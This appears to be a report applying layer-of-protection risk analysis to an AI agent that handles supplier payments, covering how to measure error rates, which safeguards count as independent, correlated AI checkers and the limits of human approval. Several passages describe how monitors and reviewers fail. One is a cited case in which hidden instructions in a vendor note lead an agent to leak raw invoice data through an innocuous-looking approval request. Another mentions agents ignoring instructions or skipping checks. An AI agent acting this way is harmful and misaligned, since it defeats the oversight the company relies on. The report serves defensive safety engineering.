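Real errors can also serve as tests of the check, and Hokstad calculates the average PFD on that assumption. For the agent, this works only if somebody reviews what the check has blocked. At 20 errors a year, a working check should block about five in three months, and the chance that it blocks none by luck is $e^{-5}$, under 1%. Three months without a blocked error therefore mean either that the check has stopped working or that the agent has improved, and the company should find out which.

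### Measuring the agent's error rate

The rates in these calculations, 5% for false requests and one in 2,000 for invoices, should come from trials of the company's own agent. A common error takes relatively few trials to measure. If a test copy of the agent accepts 20 of 400 varied false requests, the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%.

Rare errors take far more trials to measure. At 95% confidence, $n$ trials without an error rule out only rates above $3/n$ per trial, just as a year without an error rules out only rates above three a year. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 trials without an error, which is nine months of invoices. If one error occurs, it needs about 47,000 trials in total.

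The same rule applies to any software. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that it takes roughly three billion clean runs to show a failure rate of one in a billion. It also describes reducing that number by proving that most inputs can't cause a failure and sampling only the rest. Suppose ordinary code handles the simplest 90% of invoices and somebody proves that the code can't make the error. The agent then needs an error rate below one in 1,000 on the remaining 10%, which takes only 3,000 clean trials to show.

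Good safeguards also reduce the amount of testing needed. With both layers in place, the fraud scenario meets its target as long as the agent accepts no more than one false request a year. If six false requests arrive each year, the agent can accept up to 17% of them, and about 18 trials with no false request accepted would be enough to support that limit. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies a related method to robots, using HAZOP and fault trees to turn a safety target for the whole system into a target for the part that relies on machine learning.

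These calculations are valid only if the trials resemble the real work. Dong and colleagues insist on an *operational profile*, a description of how often each kind of input will occur in use. For invoices, that means including scanned, handwritten and foreign ones in the right proportions. False requests are harder to sample because thieves change their methods. An agent's results on eighteen crude forgeries would be very weak evidence of how it would handle a request sent from a supplier's stolen email account.

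Running the same invoice many times is useful, but it measures how consistently an agent handles that one invoice. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) repeats tasks with agents that operate a computer and sorts the tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never completes. The usual measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of $k$ runs. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and each run is independent, it succeeds on all three of three runs 73% of the time ($0.9^3$). If it instead always fails on the same tenth of the tasks and always completes the rest, pass^3 is 90%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cautions that runs are often not independent, so raising the success rate to a power can mislead.

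Recent models show both inconsistent and persistent failures. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage business analysis, gave agents three attempts at each task. On one group of tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash was right at least once on 54% and all three times on 31%, so a large part of its trouble was inconsistency. On another group, failures persisted from one attempt to the next. Of 13 agents, 11 got no task right all three times, and the best did so on 11%.

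The payments company gets 30,000 runs by testing 300 invoices 100 times each. But if the agent's errors depend on the invoice, the company has effectively tested only 300 cases, and finding no errors shows only that the error rate is below 1%. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists estimating such limits from linked runs as an open problem.

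Repeated runs can still help with forecasting. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each of a set of questions. Even questions that the model normally refuses had a small chance of getting a harmful answer. The researchers fitted a trend to the ten highest probabilities and extended it to predict the worst case among many more questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time.

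That is about as accurate as LOPA requires. A company could try the same with invoices by measuring how often the agent misreads each one. However, the 86% may not hold for payments. Jones and colleagues tested requests for dangerous chemical and biological information on Claude models from 2024, with attackers who didn't adapt, and the forecasts can change with the choice of questions.

Deliberately attacking the agent can reveal a failure, but it doesn't measure how likely that failure is, a distinction made in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). If a tester finds an email that fools the agent after a week of searching, the company still doesn't know the agent's error rate on ordinary requests. But it does know that a thief could find the same email, so it should repeat the fraud calculation with an acceptance rate close to 100%.

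### Why a benchmark score is not an error rate

A LOPA needs the frequency of one particular harmful error, which most published tests don't measure. The Remote Labor Index, for example, gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. A model that scored 40% would not necessarily get 60% of payments wrong, because most invoices are far easier than a freelance project, and a project can fall short because it is incomplete or ugly, which harms nobody.

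Tests that look for harmful errors, such as the 26 customer service tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used, are too small to show how often those errors occur. The same researchers found that two years of new models had improved reliability only slightly, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A company shouldn't lower the error rate it assumes in its LOPA just because a new model scores higher on accuracy.

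An agent's risk depends on its set-up as well as its model. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record of what each agent at a bank is allowed to do and how well it has performed. The record covers the model together with its tools, access rights and environment, because the same product poses a different risk when it has permission to change live data. The bank tests the agent repeatedly in its own systems, including cases with unclear instructions, failing tools and hostile messages. A vendor's test results can supplement this evidence but can't replace it.

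Hsu and colleagues also want the firm to set minimum results before the runs begin. An agent that falls below a safety minimum fails, even if its average is good. The payments company could use a figure from the LOPA as its minimum, such as the 17% limit on accepting false requests.

### Numbers that nobody has measured

A sceptic could object that every figure in the fraud calculation is a guess, and that multiplying four guesses together only makes them look more credible. The finance director might then sign off because the result is "once in 333 years".

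The nuclear industry's experience supports the sceptic. According to Bridges and colleagues, companies that wanted to build reactors had to show that the risk of a core meltdown was one in a million per reactor per year, and every study arrived at that figure. The world's commercial reactors have since run for about 9,000 reactor-years. Bridges and colleagues count five published meltdowns and say that three more went unpublished. That puts the actual frequency between one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 per reactor-year, at least several hundred times the forecast. The count is crude and combines very different reactors, but those flaws can hardly explain so large a gap.

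Bridges and colleagues conclude that a calculated frequency below once in 10,000 years is meaningless, because mistakes by the people who run and maintain the plant will outweigh everything in the calculation. The limit for physical injury, in the last row of the company's table, is that same frequency, so no LOPA could convincingly show that the agent stays well below it. This is another reason to remove the agent's access to home addresses.

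They advise relying on the comparison between options rather than on the numbers themselves. The fraud scenario shows why this can work. Suppose the company doesn't know whether the agent accepts 0.5%, 5% or 50% of false requests. It is considering the bank's name check alone, the name check with better instructions that halve the agent's acceptance rate, and the name check with a call-back.

| Design | Thefts a year if the agent accepts 0.5% | If it accepts 5% | If it accepts 50% |
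|---|---|---|---|
| Name check | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Name check and better instructions | 0.0015 | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| Name check and call-back | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.03 |

The call-back is the best option in every column, so the company can choose between the designs without knowing the acceptance rate. The better instructions would be more effective only if the call-back failed more than half the time.

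The ranking doesn't show the company whether the best design is good enough. At a 50% acceptance rate, even the design with the call-back leaves a theft every 33 years, and the company would have to add a layer or take the authority away. A sensitivity test shows which guess matters. The company can measure the acceptance rate with a few hundred test requests, and a result near 5% would rule out the last column, at least for the kinds of request it tried. The number of false requests matters just as much. At a 5% acceptance rate, the design with the call-back misses its target if thieves send more than 20 a year, so the company should also track how many it receives.

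Rankings are less reliable when the designs fail for different reasons. If the company compared the agent with a clerk who makes the changes by hand, the acceptance rate would affect only one of the two estimates, so a wrong guess at it could reverse the ranking.

The table is also correct only if the name check and the call-back fail independently. If every trick that defeated one also defeated the other, the two together would make the theft only ten times less frequent. It would then happen about once every 33 years, the same as with the name check alone.

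## Which automated safeguards count as independent

A company can add automated safeguards to an agent in an afternoon, but most of the usual ones earn no credit in a LOPA against a given error, because they rely on the agent, act too late, or lack a part they need to stop the loss.

### The tests for credit

A team can test whether a safeguard qualifies as an independent protection layer (IPL) by asking four questions:

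1. Can the safeguard stop this scenario alone, and in time?
2. Does it share anything with the initiating event or with another layer that already has credit?
3. Does the company know how often it fails?
4. Can somebody check that it still works?

To stop a loss, a safeguard has to detect the problem, decide what to do, and act. Under the British *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a safeguard that lacks any of these functions is only an improvement to another layer. For example, a high-level alarm on a tank is incomplete without someone to respond and a separate valve or pump to shut off. A program that marks suspicious invoices but leaves them in the agent's queue is also incomplete.

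Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* points out that the same safeguard may qualify as an independent protection layer against one hazard but not another. The team therefore has to reassess each safeguard for every scenario.

In the simplest form of layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a safeguard that shares any part with the initiating event gets no credit. If two safeguards share a part, only one gets credit, and Primatech suggests choosing the one with the higher probability of failure on demand (PFD) to be cautious.

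Bridges and colleagues have seen many analysts take failure rates from a published list without confirming that their own equipment achieves them. If a company's own tests show a higher failure rate, it should use that rate instead of the listed one. AIChE's criteria also include access security and control of changes, so neither an agent nor anyone who has taken it over should be able to switch off the safeguard.

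### What a safeguard may share with the agent

Seven shared parts are worth checking. The examples come from the payments company.

| Shared part | How one failure defeats both | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent and its checker misread the same invoice layout | A fixed rule, or a check that uses other evidence |
| Prompt | Someone copies a mistaken instruction into both | Instructions that another person writes from the design intent |
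| Input text | The same forged email misleads both | The bank's record of who owns the account |
| Data source | Both trust a supplier record that the agent has edited | A copy of the old record that the agent cannot edit |
| Credentials | Whoever takes over the agent's login can also change the safeguard | A login that none of the agent's tools can reach |
| Supplier | An outage or update affects both on the same night | A system that blocks payments when the checker does not reply |
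| Operator | One administrator sets up both wrongly | A second administrator |

The fuel storage standards let a company take credit for up to two functions that run through the same control computer, if it can show that they are independent enough. Some operating companies refuse to credit the second function. The sensors and valves must be separate, because they cause most of the failures. In an agent, the model corresponds to the control computer, but it probably makes most of the mistakes, so it is the worst part to share.

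For any check, the standards recommend asking why the checker would notice an error that the person doing the task missed. The check has no benefit if both use the same wrong information, or if it never starts. If the agent itself has to call the checker, it can skip the check just as it can skip any other step.

### Eight safeguards against three errors

The table applies these tests to eight common safeguards and three errors from the payments study. One credit means a PFD of 0.1. The credits are illustrative and assume that the company has tested each safeguard.

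| Safeguard | A supplier's payments go to a thief | The agent pays $30,000.00 as $3 million | The agent accepts $20 too much on one invoice in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the agent's prompt | None | None | None |
| No permission to edit bank details | Removes the error | None | None |
| Payment cap in the bank's system | None | One | None |
| Fixed rule that checks each tool call | None by itself | One | One |
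| Overnight hold with reversal | None | None by itself | None |
| Limit on payments per day | None | None | None |
| Monthly reconciliation | None | None | One |
| Stop command | None | None by itself | None |

**Instruction.** The fuel storage standards give no credit for a procedure, because a procedure cannot detect a hazard or act on it. They also treat self-checking as part of the operator's own reliability. For the same reason, the agent's check of the sender's address received no credit in the fraud calculation. An instruction fails whenever the agent does not follow it, as happened at SaaStr.

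**Permission limit.** If the agent has no permission to edit bank details, it can't make the wrong edit, so the team removes the scenario and doesn't need a probability of failure on demand (PFD) for the limit. A fraud that fools a clerk is a separate scenario with its own frequency. The limit fails if the agent can reach the same records another way, such as through a bulk-import tool, or if somebody restores the permission and forgets to remove it.

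**Payment cap.** A $25,000 cap in the bank's system would block the $3 million payment without using the agent's model, data or login. It would not stop the thief, because a clerk rather than the agent schedules the largest supplier's payments. If the team has already counted the cap when rating the worst loss at $350,000, it can't count the cap again to lower its estimate of how often that loss would occur. Caps mostly fail because somebody raises them, for instance to clear a backlog.

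A fixed rule in a program between the agent and the payment system could refuse any payment larger than the purchase order. This counts as an independent safeguard only if the agent can't edit the orders. A rule that checked the payment against the supplier's record would allow a payment to the thief's account, because the agent has already put that account in the record. Comparing the account with the last account paid for that supplier would reveal the change, but someone would still have to find out whether the change was genuine, so the rule would be the first part of the call-back and not a separate layer.

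A fixed rule reliably blocks what it describes, so most of its failures are cases that its author didn't think of. Published results therefore vary with how well the rules cover the test cases. Bensalem and colleagues cite AgentSpec, a language for writing such rules, which prevented unsafe actions in over 90% of tests with coding agents, and Agent-C, which perfectly enforced rules about the order of actions on retail and airline tasks. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested 174 rules that search the text of an agent's proposed action for dangerous patterns. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two collections that developers had used to write or improve them, but 53% in a third collection, on cloud computing and other subjects that the rules did not cover. A company should therefore measure a rule set's probability of failure on demand (PFD) on its own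 invoices.

**Hold and stop command.** An overnight hold gives another safeguard time to work, and a stop command gives it a way to act, but neither detects anything. Suppose the payment run enters the hold at 6 p.m., a program compares it with the orders at 8 a.m., and the bank releases the money at 10 a.m. That leaves two hours to cancel a wrong payment, so the hold, the comparison and the cancellation could together earn one credit. The hold fails if urgent payments bypass it or if it ends on a Sunday when nobody is working.

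A stop command should revoke the agent's access or freeze the account rather than send the agent a message asking it to stop, because the agent would have to read and obey the message. Even after a stop command, payments that have already reached the bank may continue. Stopping a theft as fast as the one at Binance would take an automatic trigger.

**Rate limit.** A limit on the number of payments reduces the size of a repeated error but doesn't affect a single one. Suppose the company has no daily cap and limits the agent to 200 payments a day. If the agent pays an average night's 160 invoices twice, the limit blocks 120 of the duplicates. The other 40 cost $100,000, much less than the $400,000 that all 160 would cost, but still in the same band of the company's table. A limit of 170 would cut the loss to $25,000, but it would also stop genuine payments on any busy day.

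Monthly reconciliation, which compares the bank statement with the orders, comes too late to prevent the theft or the $3 million payment, because the money has already left the account. It can still limit the $20 overpayments, which build up slowly. Reconciliation is independent only if it uses the bank's own statement and the original orders rather than the agent's report of what it paid.

### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

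Suppose the agent drops the decimal point from a very large invoice once a year. The company tolerates a loss of that size once in 100 years. With the cap and the order rule in place, the frequency is $1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$ per year, which just meets the target.

Now suppose an engineer discovers that the cap is a setting in the company's payment program, not in the bank's system. The order rule runs in the same program, so an update that resets the program would disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, quotes the nuclear industry's definition, in which two or more components are in a failed state at once, or within a short time, as a direct result of a shared cause.

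The usual way to allow for this is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats the other layer too, and that the remaining failures are independent. For two layers with the same PFD, $p$, the chance that both fail is

$$P_{\text{both}} \approx \beta p + \left((1-\beta)p\right)^2$$

If $p = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is $0.01 + 0.0081 = 0.0181$. The loss then happens about once in 55 years, and the company misses its target. A third rule in the same program wouldn't fix this. In the simple version of the model, a common cause defeats every layer in the group, so the first term stays at 0.01 however many layers the company adds.

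Zio (2025) gives a more extreme example in a lecture on dependent failures. Fifteen independent components, each failing with probability 0.2, would all fail together about three times in 100 billion. If they share a power supply that fails once in 100,000, the system fails at least that often, which is roughly 300,000 times the rate for independent components. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to AI safety, calculating that ten measures with a failure probability of 0.1 each would all fail together once in ten billion if they were independent.

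Engineers often estimate $\beta$ for hardware by scoring a list of questions about how a plant designs, installs and operates its equipment. No comparable scoring system exists for estimating how often an AI checker repeats an agent's mistakes, so a company has to measure this directly.

### A second AI model as checker

A second model that reviews the agent's decisions is easy to add, and in demonstrations it catches a lot. Its value depends on how often it misses an error *given that the agent has already made it*:

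$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{agent misses}) \times P(\text{checker misses} \mid \text{agent misses})$$

Suppose the company tests a checker on 1,000 varied false requests to change bank details. The agent accepts 50 of them. The checker misses 100, including 25 of the 50 that the agent accepts. The company needs the checker only for those 50, because the agent would refuse the other 950 anyway. The relevant miss rate is therefore 50%, which is too high for the one credit that the overall rate of 10% would suggest.

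If this checker replaced the bank's name check in the fraud scenario, the calculation would be:

| Assumption about the checker | Calculation | Thefts a year | Target of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fails independently of the agent | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.003 | Met |
| It misses half of what fooled the agent | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.015 | Missed |

The last 0.1 in each row is for the call-back. To meet the target, the checker could miss at most a third of the requests that fooled the agent. A checker that misses half gets no credit when credits come in factors of ten, but it may still be worth having. If the company adds it and keeps the name check, expected thefts fall from 0.003 to 0.0015 a year.

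#### How often models miss the same errors

A second safeguard can realistically miss half of the dangerous actions that get past the first. Yang also gave the agents' proposed actions to several AI models and asked whether to block them. Of 560 dangerous actions, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus each missed 59, or 10.5%. If their errors were independent, they would have shared about six misses, but they shared 29. Haiku therefore missed 49% of the actions that got past Opus, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.46 in the beta-factor model. Adding a third Claude model reduced the shared misses only from 29 to 26.

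The fixed rules did much better as a partner. They missed 13.4% of the actions on their own, slightly more than either model, but they and Opus missed only seven of the same ones, against about eight expected by chance. Yang expresses the difference as an equivalent number of independent layers,

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

where $P_{\text{joint}}$ is the share of dangerous actions that every layer misses and $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. Haiku and Opus together are worth 1.3 layers, and Opus and the rules are worth 2.1.

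These figures are limited because they describe a pair of checkers on a fixed set of test actions, not an agent and its checker. Yang found no sign that the rules and the models fail together but did not have enough data to establish that they are independent. Even so, the difference between 29 shared misses and seven is large enough to matter. Yang also added rules for cloud systems, which cut the rules' own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three models would have let through. A company that compares safeguards by their individual scores could easily buy one that adds nothing to those it already has.

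Models miss the same things partly because some cases are hard for any model. Yang estimated that this explains between 32% and 62% of the overlap, depending on the measure of difficulty used.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often a checker would miss an error. But a checker that would have given the same wrong answer is likely to approve it. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models, the graders overrated those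 less accurate than themselves.

#### Whether a different supplier helps

Evidence is mixed on whether buying the checker from another company makes it more independent. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Upgrading both the agent and the checker could therefore make their errors more alike. Yang tested a DeepSeek model alongside the Claude models and found no clear advantage from mixing companies.

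OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked better in Yang's tests, partly because it often referred an action to a human. Assuming someone handles every referral correctly, GPT-5.5 missed six of the 59 actions that Haiku missed, which is enough for a full credit. Assuming no one does, Haiku missed 76 actions and GPT-5.5 missed 31 of them (41%).

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) is more encouraging. It compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as checkers of other agents' work, and their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. If "overlap" means the share of all errors by either model that both made, and the models err equally often, then each would repeat about 28% or 34% of another's errors. Both figures are close to the one third the payments company could accept. But the errors include cases where the checkers rejected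 good work, so the figures don't apply directly to the company's case.

Using different models can help even when their failures are far from independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program. AI coding agents produced 48 versions, using models from several companies and three programming languages. Over a million test inputs, two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected from independent failures. Many of these inputs involved hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which suggests that a clearer design intent would prevent some of the failures a checker would otherwise have to catch. Taking a majority vote within groups of three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. That is about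 a third of the original number, whereas a safeguard must usually reduce failures at least tenfold to receive credit.

A model is a particularly poor judge of its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. If the agent and the checker must use the same kind of technology, they should at least be different models.

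#### Why more checkers add less and less

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models mathematically what happens when a company adds more checkers of the same kind. Each error has its own probability $\alpha$ of getting past a checker. An obvious error might have an $\alpha$ of 0.05 and a subtle one 0.9. The share of errors that pass $k$ checks is the average of $\alpha^k$ across all errors. In practice, the early checks remove the obvious errors, so later checks face mostly subtle ones and remove a smaller proportion of them. That proportion would stay the same from check to check if every error had the same $\alpha$.

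In Han's main example, each check misses 30% of errors on average, and the correlation between two checks of the same error is 0.3. The first check misses 30% of the errors, the second misses 51% of those the first missed, and the fifth misses 74% of those that reach it. If half of the answers were wrong to begin with, 4.7% of those that pass all five checks are still wrong, about 20 times the 0.24% expected if the checks were independent. Extra checks also reject correct answers, and Han shows that beyond a certain number they can make the accepted answers less reliable.

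Errors that none of the checkers ever catch also set a minimum failure rate. Suppose 40% of the false requests that fool the agent come from suppliers' stolen mailboxes, with nothing in the email to give them away. Then at least 40% will pass every checker that reads only the email. With the call-back, this leaves at least $0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.012$ thefts a year, so the company misses its target however many of these AI checkers it adds.

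Han recommends changing the model family or the source of evidence instead of adding checks. For the payments company, changing the evidence is the better choice, because a different model would still have only the same email to read. The email can't change the bank's record of who owns the new account, so the bank's name check can catch a request that looks perfect.

### Testing safeguards with planted errors

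The company could send a wrong invoice through its payment check every morning as a proof test, which is a planned test of whether a safeguard still works. If the check catches all of 200 such planted errors, the company can be 95% confident that the check's PFD is below $3/200$, or 1.5%. That is enough for one credit, which needs about 30 clean results, but not for two, which need about 300.

The 1.5% applies only to errors like the planted ones, so an AI checker should be tested with a varied set of errors. Variety matters less when testing a payment cap. One attempt to pay $25,001 tests a $25,000 cap better than 200 attempts to pay $3 million. Caps mostly fail when somebody changes a setting, so the company should repeat the test often.

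The planted cases should also go through the whole system. Testing the checker by itself would not reveal that the payment program pays regardless of the checker's result, or pays when the checker takes too long to reply. The planted payments can go to an account that the company owns, so the company loses no money if one gets through. Switching the checker off for a few minutes is also a useful way to test whether payments stop without it.

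To test an AI checker, the company needs errors that have already fooled the agent. Han advises using the agent's own mistakes instead of synthetic ones, and cites a survey that shows how much the choice matters. The 14 models in the survey missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when they checked their own work, but caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

If the agent accepts 5% of false requests, the company needs to test about 600 to find 30 that fool the agent. If the checker misses no more than five of those 30, the company can be 95% confident that the checker misses fewer than a third of such requests, which is enough for the fraud scenario with a call-back. The agent and the checker may both answer the same case differently on another day, so it helps to run each case several times. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across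 Language Models* (2026) ran each model five times on every question and compared every run of one model with every run of the other, which gives 25 comparisons per question.

Clerks who remember real frauds and mistakes are a better source of false requests than the agent's own model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that when models build, defend and test the same software, their shared blind spots can leave flaws that no stage finds. Once the clerks have supplied examples, a model can produce variations on them.

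A safeguard can lose its credit between tests if the supplier switches the model it runs on. In Yang's study, the supplier answered 50 of 112 batches of requests with a version of Claude Opus other than the one requested, and in most of those batches only the field recording which model had replied showed the switch. The payments company should log that field for its checker and repeat the planted cases when the version changes.

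Real errors are also evidence. Bridges and colleagues count a near miss whenever a scenario reaches the last one or two layers of protection, or someone finds a layer that has stopped working. They expect 20 to 100 near-miss reports for every loss but put the actual ratio in industry at about two. A payment system can log every blocked payment automatically, so an accounts department could report many more near misses per loss if someone reads the log.

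## What human approval is worth as a safeguard

People who worry about what an agent might do usually propose that a person approve its actions. Approval is easy to add and to explain to an auditor, and most agents already ask for it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found that commercial agents rely on the user's approval and often offer only one alternative, which is review by an AI model.

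In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), analysts usually give a person who responds to an alarm at most one credit, which corresponds to a probability of failure on demand of 0.1. A clerk who approves every payment the agent schedules would probably get no credit, because the clerk gets no signal about which payment is wrong.

### Where the figure of 0.1 comes from

Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, assign a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 at best to an operator responding to an alarm. They say that even with excellent training, procedures and equipment, people fail to diagnose and answer a critical alarm about one time in ten, or slightly less. The 0.1 figure fits data on nuclear control rooms that the reliability analyst Alan Swain published in 1983. Swain put the chance of a correct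 diagnosis at 90% if the operator has at least 10 minutes, and 99% with 40 minutes.

Britain's safety regulator, HSE, uses the same limit. Its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* allows a company to claim that an alarm and the operator who answers it reduce a risk by a factor of up to 10. A company that claims more must treat the whole arrangement as a safety instrumented system, which has stricter requirements. Some companies count no risk reduction from people, according to Process Improvement Institute (2010), partly because a site's human error rate is hard to measure.

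Bridges and colleagues accept the 0.1 figure on expert judgment alone only if the operator has at least 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act, has explicit criteria and instructions, can respond without help, and can see whether the response worked. The operator also needs training and regular practice. A response gets no credit in LOPA if the operator would have to diagnose a fault that nobody has seen before.

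In 98 drills covering 12 alarms at three companies, every operator responded correctly and in time, taking two to seven minutes on average. If the alarms are similar enough to pool, the failure rate is below about 3% at 95% confidence. Bridges and colleagues suggest doubling the error rate from a drill to allow for the stress of a real event. That raises the upper limit to about 6%, which is still low enough for one credit.

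However, a clerk who approves payments mostly has to notice errors, and the drills didn't test whether operators would notice an alarm. Each drill began when somebody handed the operator a card describing the alarm.

### Looking for one wrong payment in 2,000

A clerk who takes 30 seconds to approve each of 40,000 payments a year spends 333 hours on approvals, or 80 minutes every payment day. If one payment in 2,000 is wrong, the clerk has 20 errors to find each year, separated on average by nearly 17 hours of approvals.

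Bridges and colleagues offer a formula for estimating a person's PFD. It starts from an error rate of 0.0008 and multiplies it by factors for working conditions and for practice. The practice factor is

$$PF = \left(\frac{250}{n}\right)^{0.6} + 0.4\left(\frac{n}{1000}\right)^2$$

where $n$ is how many times a year the person makes the response, in drills or in earnest. For 20 errors a year, the factor is about 4.6. A boring task that needs full attention for more than 45 minutes multiplies the error rate by 5, ordinary tiredness doubles it, and a poor screen that leaves the clerk to do sums in the head multiplies it by 10. The result is

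$$0.0008 \times 4.6 \times 5 \times 2 \times 10 \approx 0.37$$

which is too high for any credit. With a good screen it would be about 0.04, and the clerk would earn one credit. But the formula is for a person who responds to an alarm or some other call for action, so it is probably too generous to a clerk who gets no warning.

Psychologists have studied the unwarned case for two decades, mostly with pictures. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts a 2005 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search simulated baggage. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed quadrupled. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but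 only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Payment errors, at 0.05%, are below even that lower threshold, and any one kind of error, such as a lost decimal point, is rarer still.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People remained about as able to tell a target from a distractor, but they required more evidence before reporting one. This was true of radiologists and airport screeners as much as of novices.

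The clerk would have good reason to do the same. If the clerk questions 90% of wrong payments and 2% of correct ones, 18 queries a year would be justified and 800 would not. After dozens of calls to suppliers about invoices that turn out to be fine, most people would start to let small oddities pass.

These experiments may exaggerate the problem for payments. Few of them used targets rarer than 1%, and Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies with dramatic results were more likely to be published. The shift was also larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, which rarely happens at work. Comparing two numbers on a screen may also be easier than finding a knife in an X-ray.

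### How people approve agents' requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of human approval. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

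Anthropic used the experiment to justify replacing these prompts with its own automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no project of their own to protect. But Anthropic's records of ordinary use are consistent with the experiment's result, since users approve 97% of permission prompts and start a quarter of interactive sessions with the prompts switched off.

If the payments clerk did as well as the people in these studies, the year's 20 errors would turn out like this:

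| The clerk catches errors as often as | Share caught | Errors missed | Hours of approval for each error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator who just meets the LOPA limit | 90% | 2 | 19 |
| Game players looking for very rare items | 27% | 15 | 62 |
| Testers approving a coding agent's commands | 13.6% | 17 | 123 |
| The same testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 19 | 333 |

People do better when bad requests are common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked only about 60% of these, even though they made up more than a third of the actions. Some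 of the seven were arguably helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed.

Human approval can fail partly because prompts don't show users enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that their scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They warn designers that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue, so a system shouldn't treat it as permission for future actions.

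Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking it, may add to this, because the clerk sees the agent's conclusion before forming one. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which code changes written with AI went through faster than purely human ones and drew fewer comments, though those changes may have been simpler. The effect of bias on payment approvals is hard to separate from that of boredom, but a planted error measures their combined effect.

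### When the reviewer is not independent

A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary can't catch anything the summary omits. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an auditor. A vendor's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer has no reason to refuse.

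The reviewer may also rely on the same forged document as the agent. If the agent copies an account number from a thief's email into a record, a careful clerk who compares the two will find that they match. More time or training wouldn't help, because the clerk is checking whether the agent copied the number correctly, not whether the request is genuine.

Analysts also sometimes credit the same person twice. Bridges and colleagues give an operator no credit for correcting their own mistake, because its cause, such as illness or a faulty instruction, may still be present. Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (HSL, 2016) calls it "problematic" to demonstrate an operator's independence in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA).

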